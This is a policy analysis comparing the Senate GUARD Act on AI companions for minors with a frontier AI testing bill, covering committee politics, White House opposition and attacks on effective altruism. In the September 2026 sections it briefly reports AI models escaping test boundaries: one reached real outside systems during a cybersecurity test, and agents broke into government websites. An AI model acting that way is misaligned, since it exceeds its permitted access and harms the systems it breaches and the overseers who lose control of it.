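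The coalition later grew, mostly by adding groups and officials of the same kinds. More than 400 parents wrote to the committee before the markup, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies. The National Parents Union cited a letter from the attorneys general of 33 states. In March 2026, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and several conservative family groups launched the Alliance for a Better Future to press for AI rules, as Axios reported in *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). The alliance endorsed the House version of the GUARD Act a month later.

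The AI LEAD Act had a shorter list of supporters. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* names twelve, among them Encode, trial lawyers, parents' groups and child-safety organizations. In the release, Encode's policy chief, Adam Billen, argued that Congress had been wrong to shield social media companies from liability and should not repeat the mistake with AI, but he did not mention extinction or loss of control.

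Encode states those concerns openly on its website, warning that AI could "enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty, and even entirely escape human control." It also takes credit for helping to pass an Illinois law that requires outside audits of frontier AI companies' safety practices. Encode treats protecting children and preventing catastrophe as parts of the same program, so it would be a mistake to treat its support for the AI LEAD Act as a cover for its concern about catastrophe.

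### Objections to the bills

Some child-safety groups wanted changes to the GUARD Act. On the day Hawley introduced it, eight organizations welcomed the bill in Fairplay's *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025) but asked for a stronger definition of companions and better-targeted age checks. They thought it would be more effective to prohibit features that keep children engaged at the expense of their wellbeing. Three of the eight had endorsed the AI LEAD Act, which pressures companies to change their designs.

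Civil-liberties groups objected most to the age checks, which would require companies to check adults too in order to keep children out. EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank, and that others would stop using a service rather than identify themselves. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, added that hackers have repeatedly broken into age-verification services. The amended bill requires companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it in transit and not share it with anyone else. These rules would reduce the damage from a breach but could not prevent one. The committee did more for privacy by dropping age checks for chatbots that are not companions.

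Another complaint was that companies couldn't tell which products the bill covered. Before the amendment, EFF gave the example of a teenager who contacts a shop's customer-service chatbot about an order. A shop that was unsure of its obligations might block minors. The amended definition makes that much less likely, because few customers form a sustained relationship with a customer-service chatbot. The definition is less helpful for a homework assistant. If a student told it about a painful breakup, whether it counted as a companion could depend on how warmly it replied. With a possible penalty of $250,000, a cautious company might still block teenagers.

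Neither version of the bill would let parents give permission for a companion, an omission that EFF criticized in the original. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from a technology-policy think tank, made the same complaint about the amended bill and called it a ban that would trample free speech. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* also criticized the original bill's criminal standard as vague. The committee tightened that standard to punish what a chatbot does to minors rather than the risk that it might do it.

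NetChoice argued that the courts would strike the bill down, citing *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court rejected California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The precedent is a serious problem for the sponsors, but in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check their visitors' ages. Companion chatbots fall between the two cases, because some of their conversations are sexual and most are not. The amended bill has a clause that would preserve the rest of the law if a court struck down one part, so the drafters probably expected a challenge.

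Hawley replied to the critics that the bill would not ban all chatbots and that companies could still offer children suitable ones for learning and leisure. He is right about chatbots in general, but the bill would ban compan
 chatbots for everyone under 18. He called his approach "very modest," according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, and said he had sometimes thought the sponsors should go further. Blumenthal warned his colleagues that they would "hear a lot about the First Amendment" from the companies' lobbyists and urged them to listen to the parents, which was politically effective but did not answer the legal objection.

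The AI LEAD Act's critics were more worried about the economy. Reason argued that the bill would set American AI back. The sponsors answered in a one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. They said companies would remain free to decide how to develop their systems and would only have to answer for the results. That freedom could be expensive for a small developer, which would not know how much care was enough until a court ruled.

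### Whether bills about children are evidence on the safety label

The GUARD Act fits well with the view that senators backed these bills for their own reasons. Hawley and Blumenthal had parents' testimony and the support of dozens of child-protection groups. They didn't need ideas or support from AI safety advocates, so they had little reason to care about the advocates' reputation. A senator can vote to keep children away from AI companions without taking predictions of human extinction seriously.

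Some supporters of the bill, such as Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, stressed that the harms it addresses "aren't hypothetical," as she put it in a 2026 release from Congressman Blake Moore's office on the House version. People who warn of AI catastrophe cannot say the same about their main concern. State officials have treated the fight over chatbots largely as a continuation of the one over social media. When eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, many of their accusations echoed claims that Meta had recently settled, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

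Concern about chatbots and minors still has some overlap with frontier safety. Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, as his office announced in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Google, Meta and OpenAI also develop frontier models. A lawmaker who concludes that OpenAI released a chatbot without proper testing may more readily believe that it would do the same with a more dangerous system. The AI LEAD Act would connect the two problems in law, because a developer that had skipped testing would find it hard to prove that it took reasonable care.

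The campaigners had also worked together before. In May 2025 Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led 77 organizations in opposing the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, according to Common Sense Media (2025). Child-safety groups were thus already campaigning with a group concerned about catastrophic risk several months before the chatbot bills appeared. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), the Future of Life Institute brought church leaders, conservatives and union representatives together in New Orleans in January 2026. That meeting came too late to have prompted the bills, but it may have helped keep their supporters together.

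Encode's endorsement is the most useful evidence here. Encode had cosponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Leicht thought any congressional aide could use to identify safety advocates, yet the release on the AI LEAD Act quoted Encode. But the release came from Durbin's side of the committee. Hawley's own announcement of the bill named no endorsers, so it doesn't show whether he would have been willing to name Encode. He did publish a list of endorsers for the GUARD Act, and the only AI safety group on it was the one run by a former Republican strategist.

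## Why the chatbot bill left committee and the frontier bill did not

The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act six months after Hawley introduced it. The frontier bill has been in the Commerce Committee since September 2025 without a vote. Safety advocates cared more about the frontier bill, but the difference in outcomes is weak evidence of their standing. Most Senate bills never get a committee vote, these two had very little in common apart from their sponsors, and the GUARD Act has not become law either.

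### The GUARD Act since the markup

Hawley, Blumenthal and Katie Britt of Alabama, three of the GUARD Act's original sponsors, all sit on the Judiciary Committee, so they could argue for the bill with fellow members. The bill also had at least 14 sponsors, according to congressional records, ranging from the conservatives Mike Lee and Tom Cotton to the liberals Chris Murphy and Peter Welch.

*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), an announcement from Hawley's office, reports that the Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, in front of parents whose children had died or hurt themselves after using chatbots. The announcement gives no count, but Townhall put the vote at 22 to 0. If that is right, all 22 committee members voted for the bill, including Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that never took up Hawley's frontier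 bill. Cruz evidently has no fixed objection to regulating AI companies or to helping Hawley.

On May 11, Judiciary Committee Chairman Chuck Grassley sent the amended bill to the full Senate, where it became number 406 on the calendar, according to congressional records. The bill is now eligible for a floor vote, but Majority Leader John Thune decides whether to schedule one. There seem to be no reports that he has done so.

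Other bills on the same subject have since moved faster. The House overwhelmingly passed a package of online child-safety measures on June 29, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). On August 5, Cruz's committee approved a competing Senate package of four bills, which covers addictive design features and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The best known of the four is the Kids Online Safety Act, by Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn. Congress still has to reconcile it with the House's version, as Hagen (2026) notes in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

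The Senate package would make companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors regardless of their parents' wishes. A majority leader with time for only one chatbot measure might well prefer the one that leaves more to parents. The GUARD Act's best remaining chance is probably as part of a larger bill, and Mollenkamp has reported that senators saw the annual defense bill as a way to pass online safety legislation.

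### The frontier bill in the Commerce Committee

Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits on the Commerce Committee, but Blackburn does, and she became a cosponsor of the frontier bill in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog, said her position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, but warned that industry opposition could stop it. In June, Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed the September 2025 referral as the latest action. Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members to have sponsored the bill, and no other senator seems to have joined since.

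Blackburn may have been a poor choice to win Cruz's support. The two have a bitter, long-running rift over how to regulate AI, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. On September 30 she tried to pass a bill that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, and Cruz alone blocked it. Her name on the frontier bill is evidence that a second Republican was willing to be associated with its clauses on scheming and superintelligence, but it probably did less for the bill's chances.

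Cruz was also working on another AI bill, which Thune and Amy Klobuchar had been writing before he joined them. Aides told Roll Call that it builds on an AI accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar got out of committee in the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026), so the resignation at Anthropic that September probably sped up the talks rather than started them. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Commerce, had given feedback in the past but was not part of the negotiations.

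### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, and the next day the company disclosed that one of its models had reached real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. It was the fourth such incident, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day.

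On September 10, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. By September 11, the senators were disagreeing about how far it should go, although Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) still described it as the most likely vehicle for action that year.

Senators were discussing a draft bill that was quite strong. Companies would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions to keep their tools from causing harm, a Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters for Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The frontier bill would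 not let officials block models.

On September 14, Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In the full post, which Solender links to, he also wrote that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way and that AI and data centers would be the greatest economic engine in history. In another post that day, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." House Speaker Mike Johnson was also dismissive, though milder. He called the warnings about human extinction overstated and said of the companies, "They can self-police."

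The next day, Hawley and Blumenthal's letter asking for a vote on the frontier bill became public. They wrote that the recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do to the country's cyber infrastructure. Hawley was milder with Roll Call, saying he was glad the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and would "like to put a little more process around it." The bill would create a compulsory program backed by daily fines, so his understatement suggests that he was trying to avoid a fight with Trump.

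Republican leaders offered little encouragement. Thune called the bill he was writing with Klobuchar the "right approach" but did not know whether it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution close to a vote. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch, even though some of them had sounded alarmed about AI in public.

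On September 16 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a smaller bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a "kill switch" that the companies themselves would control. He thought this was the only AI idea that could pass soon, and told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader bill "would be impossible" before the election. He asked for unanimous consent but did not get it, The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported.

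Meanwhile, the companies gave the Senate more to worry about. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25, after reports that its agents had broken into government websites, and three days later it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 29, the heads of the leading companies went to the White House and signed a voluntary accord with Trump that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding," according to Roll Call.

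That same day, Everett and Gold reported that the Cruz-Klobuchar talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was "frustrated" by the lack of agreement. He also objected that day to Mark Warner's attempt to pass his AI risk-management bill by unanimous consent. The problem was the bill rather than Warner, since the Senate did pass two more of Warner's proposals, one to protect health care from cyberattacks and one to improve how the IRS serves taxpayers, as Belmore notes.

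### Where the bills stand in December 2026

| | GUARD Act | Frontier bill |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | October 28, 2025 | September 29, 2025 |
| Committee and chair | Judiciary, Grassley | Commerce, Cruz |
| Sponsors on the committee | Hawley, Blumenthal, Britt and others | Blackburn |
| Known Senate sponsors | At least 14 | 3 |
| Committee vote | Unanimous approval, April 30, 2026 | None |
| Latest formal step | Senate calendar, May 11, 2026 | Referral to committee, September 29, 2025 |

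Both bills will expire on January 3 unless Congress passes them in the next few weeks. If the sponsors reintroduce the GUARD Act in the new Congress, it will need another committee vote. There seem to be no reports of committee votes on the other three AI bills that Hawley introduced with Democrats in 2025.

Democrats take control in January, and many members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but Trump will still be president. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill will have to survive Trump's veto and hopes this will produce lighter regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the sponsors would need to win over many Republicans or persuade Trump to change his mind.

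Hawley and Blumenthal could get much of what they wanted from the frontier bill without it leaving committee if Cantwell or another Democrat writes a testing bill next year. In October Cantwell published her own principles for AI legislation, which include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She had already called for independent testing in a Senate floor speech.

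### How many bills stall

Most bills, like the frontier bill, do not leave committee. In recent Congresses, only about one in ten has. Even fewer become law. Members of the previous Congress introduced more than 16,000 bills and enacted 274 laws, so fewer than 2% of bills became law under their own names. The share whose provisions became law is somewhat higher, because leaders often fold smaller bills into large ones.

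A rate for AI bills is harder to give because it depends on what counts as an AI bill. Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow by September 2026. Legisletter lists nine technology bills as related to the frontier bill. By June 2026, five were still in their first committee, three had passed the House, and one had become law. These figures give a rough picture but are not a representative sample, because the site chose the bills for their subject and some have little to do with AI.

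The one bill that did become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Trump signed it in May 2025. It had a combination of advantages that few AI bills will have. Cruz and Klobuchar wrote it, it went through Cruz's committee, teenage victims spoke publicly, and the president's wife campaigned for it.

By this standard, the GUARD Act is the bill to explain, because a committee approved it within six months and most bills never get a vote. One approval out of Hawley's five AI bills is, if anything, slightly better than the usual rate.

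At this base rate, the frontier bill's failure is very weak evidence that the safety label hurt it. If the label had halved a 10% chance of leaving committee, the chance of stalling would have risen only from 90% to 95%. Someone who was 50% confident that the label had this effect should be about 51% confident after seeing the bill stall.

### The committees and their chairs

Committee membership probably explains more of the difference than any other factor. Hawley and Blumenthal sat on the committee that handled the GUARD Act but not on the one that handled the frontier bill. Cruz was also working on his own frontier legislation with the majority leader, so he had little reason to put theirs first.

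It does not explain why Cruz preferred his own version, and he may have had substantive reasons. Commerce does advance AI bills, since it approved the child-safety package unanimously. Cruz's committee clearly cared about a bill's subject as well as its sponsors. Bills can also stall in Judiciary. The AI LEAD Act went there with the support of Hawley and Dick Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat, but it does not seem to have had a markup.

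The bills' subjects also affected which committees they went to. A bill that makes it a crime to offer certain chatbots to children naturally goes to Judiciary, while one about testing technology naturally goes to Commerce. Hawley and Blumenthal might have had a better chance of keeping the frontier bill in their own committee if they had built it around lawsuits or criminal penalties. That they didn't suggests that they cared about the testing program, or that nobody was thinking very hard about where the bill would go.

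### The White House

Trump's opposition best explains why AI safety bills stalled in September 2026. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked two attempts that month to fast-track such bills. The party's leaders in both chambers declined to promise a vote. A majority leader gains little by bringing up a bill that divides his party and that the president may veto.

The president's posts came almost a year after Hawley introduced the frontier bill, so they cannot explain why Commerce ignored it until then. The administration's general hostility to AI regulation could explain it, because that hostility was already plain in 2025. But it should also have hurt the GUARD Act, which would put heavy penalties on some of the same companies, and every Republican on Judiciary apparently voted for that bill.

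Trump seems to treat children as an exception. In a December 2025 executive order that called for a federal law overriding state AI rules, he told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. Given that exception, White House opposition fits the fate of both bills, while most of the other explanations do not. But it doesn't fit Cruz and Thune's willingness to negotiate over a draft that would let the government block models. Either they expected to persuade Trump, or they did not expect the draft to advance very far.

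### Lobbying and preemption

The AI companies have plenty of money and access. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks and wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar." It is unclear from this statement what the company asked for in those meetings, or whether anybody mentioned the frontier bill. No public record seems to show that lobbyists persuaded Cruz not to take up the bill.

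A larger difficulty is that the industry also lobbies on chatbot rules. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state chatbot laws that exempt some of their key products. The trade group NetChoice and some think tanks opposed the GUARD Act. In August, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills and advised lawmakers against age verification and blanket bans, the two main parts of the GUARD Act. This opposition did not lose the bill a single vote in committee, but it may have helped narrow the text, since the committee dropped age checks for ordinary chatbots.

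Lobbying could still explain the difference if the companies fought harder over frontier testing, or if senators found it easier to ignore the companies when parents were in the room. The first explanation is a guess, though a plausible one, since handing over a model's weights is a much bigger demand than checking users' ages.

Preemption mattered more to the Cruz-Klobuchar talks than to the frontier bill. Many Republicans and companies will accept federal rules only if those rules replace the states' own. Cantwell opposes that trade if the federal standard is weak. A House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, ran into the same problem. It would require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call found that the override had made the bill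 unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats.

The frontier bill does not override state laws. Hawley and Blumenthal therefore avoided the dispute over preemption, but they had nothing to offer a senator who would accept regulation only in exchange for it. The dispute also hurt their bill indirectly. If Cruz had reached a deal with Klobuchar, he would have held a markup on frontier AI, and a member of the committee such as Blackburn could have offered parts of the frontier bill as amendments. The dispute explains why the bill did not advance in the autumn of 2026, but it explains little of the delay in the first eleven months, when Cruz could have scheduled the bill at any time.

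### Costs to companies and visible victims

The frontier bill would cover only a handful of developers, but it would require a lot from them, including their models' weights. The amended GUARD Act would require much less from a general-purpose chatbot company, although it would bar companies from selling AI companions to teenagers. A Republican who dislikes regulation could reasonably vote for the GUARD Act and not the frontier bill.

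The events of September weaken this explanation, because a bill's burden on developers does not by itself determine whether Republicans would consider it. Kennedy's bill was about as light as AI legislation can be, had a Republican author, and left companies in control of the switch, and it still failed. The draft that Cruz was negotiating would have been harder on developers than the frontier bill in at least one respect, because it would let officials block a model outright.

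Kennedy's failure is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a single objection defeats a unanimous consent request, whereas a committee needs only a majority to advance a bill. If each of the other 99 senators independently had just a 1% chance of objecting, the probability that nobody would object would be 0.99^99, or about 37%. The same caution applies to Warner's bill.

Victims are a better explanation for the GUARD Act's success. Senators find it hard to vote against a bill in front of parents whose children have died, or to tell those parents that the danger is hypothetical. Frontier AI had no comparable witnesses in 2025. By September 2026 there had been real incidents, but the victims were websites and companies rather than children. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, used part of Hawley's hearing on rogue agents to talk about fraud and harm to children, which may reflect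 what worries her constituents.

Sympathy for victims does not always get a bill passed. Deepfake victims are easy to identify, and many are famous, but Cruz still blocked Blackburn's bill to protect them. Supporters of the GUARD Act have been waiting for a floor vote since May. Victims seem to help a bill most when the committee chair already wants to act, and much less when one senator is determined to block it or the Senate calendar is crowded.

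### The safety label

The frontier bill had few sponsors. The label may have put off senators who liked the bill's substance but not who else supported it. The short list could equally reflect senators who considered the bill too expensive or expected Cruz to ignore it. No senator is on record as declining to sponsor it because of effective altruism or its donors.

Trump's posts are the strongest evidence for the label in this episode. The day before the sponsors' letter became public, he ridiculed the prediction that AI will destroy humanity, which is the doom half of the label. Republicans weighing the frontier bill then had to consider whether to support legislation against something their president had just called a hoax.

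But Trump gave economic reasons in the same post, and he was answering heads of AI companies who had asked for regulation. He would probably have opposed a compulsory testing program even if its supporters had talked only about hackers. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to lead in writing the rules. Tillis, at least, treated whether to believe the warnings as a separate question from whether to support regulation.

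Predictions of doom also helped AI bills that month. Solender found that warnings from AI companies' employees had revived existing bipartisan proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal demanded their vote then, the only time the frontier bill got much national attention. But opponents could also mock the predictions, and it is not clear whether this hurt the bills more than the attention helped them.

The label could also stop a bill earlier in the process. A chairman who associates frontier risk with unpopular donors might never put such a bill on his agenda, and nobody outside his office would know why. But Cruz spent weeks in an election year negotiating with a Democrat on a bill to prevent AI catastrophes, so any stigma the subject carried was not enough to keep him away.

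### What a comparison would need

The GUARD Act and the frontier bill make a poor natural experiment. They share their two lead sponsors and a Congress, but they differed in their committee, the chair's own plans, the White House's attitude, what they would cost companies, whether they had visible victims and how closely people associated them with AI safety. Any one of these six differences, or any combination of them, could have produced the result, which gives 63 (2^6 − 1) possible explanations. Most are far-fetched, but comparing the two bills cannot rule out any of them.

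The causes are also hard to separate. Senators may have sent the chatbot bill to the floor because of the parents, but the parents are also the reason the White House makes an exception for children, and the bill's focus on children is part of why it went to Judiciary. Removing the label from the frontier bill would not have given it any of these advantages.

A fairer test would compare two frontier bills in the same committee, with similar provisions and different backers. Mitt Romney's 2024 bill had fairly similar provisions, but he introduced it in December, with only weeks left in the Congress, so its failure is not useful evidence. Kennedy's and Warner's bills had different sponsors from the frontier bill and also failed, which at least suggests that the problem was not unique to Hawley's bill or its supporters. The next Congress could provide a better pair if Hawley and Blumenthal reintroduce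 their bill and Cantwell turns her testing principles into a bill of her own. Senators would then have to choose between two ways of testing the same models, and the reasons they gave would be better evidence than anything in the record so far.

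## Whether opponents used effective altruism ties against the bills

Opponents of AI regulation, including some senior officials, often attacked effective altruism (EA) in 2025 and 2026. None of them seems to have publicly used EA ties against Hawley, Blumenthal, the frontier bill or the GUARD Act by name. The closest case involves a House bill with other sponsors. Critics of the senators' bills talked about innovation, China, privacy and the burden on companies.

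### The attacks on the movement

In November 2025, David Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex," relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research into who pays for warnings about AI. Roytburg reported that Sacks called Open Philanthropy's grants "propaganda money" and claimed they had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI.

Weiss-Blatt's total of more than $1 billion depends heavily on one organization, the Future of Life Institute. In a post on X, reproduced in the online bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she explained that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the institute. With that money included, she put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute therefore accounts for between 40% and 60% of the total, depending on which summary is used.

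Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Their grants helped people get jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and federal agencies. Most of the money was not aimed at the public, and paying for popular videos is a recent change of strategy. ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew just over 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, although a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. This evidence supports Sacks more strongly if he means influence in Washington than if he means public opinion.

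The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, added a partisan charge in late April 2026. Its paper, *The $43 Billion Machine*, counts $5.9 billion that EA donors and people connected to Anthropic have given away and another $37.8 billion they have pledged. It puts their political donations at more than $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats, and says fellowship programs have placed sympathetic staff in Senate offices. The group also claimed the movement had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms as cover.

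The $5.9 billion is a poor measure of spending on AI policy. Only about a tenth of it is political donations, and the donors include Anthropic's investors and board members, who may give to causes unrelated to AI. Buzzetti nevertheless described the whole sum as support for Democrats and left-wing causes in the group's announcement, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*. The political imbalance is harder to dismiss, since *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 70% of effective altruists leaned left in a 2024 survey.

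Industry allies soon picked up the report. The New York Post used its figures alongside an interview with Nathan Leamer, head of the advocacy group Build American AI. Leamer accused a "huge ecosystem" of promoting doomerism without caring whether America fell behind. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the newspaper's account deceptive. The Bull Moose Project wrote in its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026) that its two reports that quarter had "meaningfully moved the conversation on the right," but it did not give a senator's vote as an example.

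By September 2026 the Pentagon was also criticizing effective altruism. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" that month. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, called the ideology "dangerous." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. His accusation seems to be more about the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models than about any bill.

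Forlini thinks the campaign was an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation. If so, it did not obviously succeed. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. But AI agents were breaking into outside systems during the same period, so the attacks on EA may have had little effect either way.

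### Humans First

The attackers' most detailed case is about Humans First, an advocacy group that gathered dozens of New Yorkers in a church hall in March 2026 to oppose the way large technology companies were imposing AI on the country. Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, represented the MAGA right. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organizers, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump. The meeting was meant to show that AI was too important for party politics, according to the Washington Examiner.

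A month later the group gave up on bipartisanship and relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" who wanted an America First policy on AI. It was led by Amy Kremer, who had been active in the Tea Party and had helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. Kremer told the Examiner that the original idea was great in theory but "it just wasn't going to work," because the left and right use different language and operate differently.

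On May 18, Humans First published a letter signed by more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon. They asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them. Their request goes further than the frontier bill, which would make companies submit to testing but would not require a model to pass.

Humans First had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that treats AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, described the connection in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who worked at the center, incorporated Humans First in California and, two months later, a companion organization for lobbying. The center has received more than $12 million from Dustin Moskovitz's grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. Schachtel complained that the Humans First website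 did not mention its founders, and he called the effort astroturf, a campaign that wealthy interests disguise as a popular movement. Sacks repeated the charge on X and linked to an article by Schachtel.

Kremer rejected it. She said Moskovitz had not given the center money for several years and Humans First was already independent when she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Examiner. "I don't know who he is." She said stories about chatbots manipulating children had drawn her to the issue and accused her critics of taking money from AI companies.

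Kremer and Schachtel could both be right about the facts, because she denies taking Moskovitz's money now, while his charge is mainly about who started the group. Even with EA founders, the group would be fake only if the conservatives who joined were promoting views they did not hold, and Schachtel doesn't claim that. He allowed that Bannon's and Glenn Beck's suspicion of AI might be sincere, and wrote that the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them." By his account, EA money helped organize conservative opposition to AI but did not create it.

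The view that EA ties did hidden damage fits this case better than it fits the frontier bill. People from an EA-backed nonprofit started a group, and within months a Trump ally was running it for conservatives only and denying any connection to the nonprofit's best-known donor. It looks as if somebody thought the association would be a problem. But Kremer's explanation for the change is also plausible, since a coalition of Bannon's followers and climate activists could easily have broken up for reasons unrelated to effective altruism.

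The letter gives some support to the view that ties to effective altruism do little political damage. More than 60 people loyal to Trump endorsed government approval of AI models, and there seem to be no reports that any of them withdrew after the accusations, though it is not clear how many knew about the group's origins when they signed. Kremer's concern about children fits the view that supporters have their own reasons for wanting regulation.

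Some groups recruit conservatives more openly. In July 2026 Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Since the group announced the project under its own name, it presumably does not expect that name to ruin the project.

Schachtel named Bannon, Beck and Allen, but no senator or federal bill. He warned "conservative legislators" that they would be handing control of AI to the people who had recruited them. His main accusation, that "safety" is a cover for censorship, would fit the GUARD Act better than the frontier bill, because the GUARD Act restricts what chatbots may do with minors and the frontier bill has no rules about speech. He came close to making that connection when he wrote that "safety" could mean child protection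 one moment and suppression of inconvenient opinions the next.

### What critics said about Hawley and his bills

Opponents had material for the same attack on the frontier bill. MIRI, whose president co-wrote a book predicting human extinction, had published praise of the bill, as had Americans for Responsible Innovation in MacKenzie's release. Politico reported in 2023 that Blumenthal's office was hosting a Horizon fellow.

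Before either bill existed, the libertarian magazine Reason published *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, which blamed the movement's "doomsayers" for proposals to create powerful new AI agencies. But when Reason attacked the frontier bill and the AI LEAD Act in October 2025, it did not mention effective altruism. Its objections were that the bills would burden companies and hurt American competitiveness, and that Hawley's fears about jobs were exaggerated.

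Reason returned to Hawley's bills in 2026 in *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, and again did not use EA against them. The article warned that age checks under the GUARD Act would expose users' identity documents, citing AU10TIX, a verification company that had left such data exposed for more than a year. It also said the frontier bill would let the Energy Department nationalize a company's technology if the department thought an accident likely enough, which would discourage anyone from building better models. This overstates the bill, which would not give officials the power to nationalize technology.

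Other critics attacked Hawley's general outlook. A few weeks before the frontier bill appeared, Pethokoukis (2025) called one of Hawley's speeches an "anti-AI screed" in *Luddite's lament*. After Hawley published an essay in The Free Press, Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compared him to Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders. She argued in *Senator Hawley's AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*, from Chicago's Morning Answer, that they all like big government when they get to run it. She thought age checks probably violated the First Amendment and that people who feared Elon Musk's control of AI should fear the Chinese Communist Party's more.

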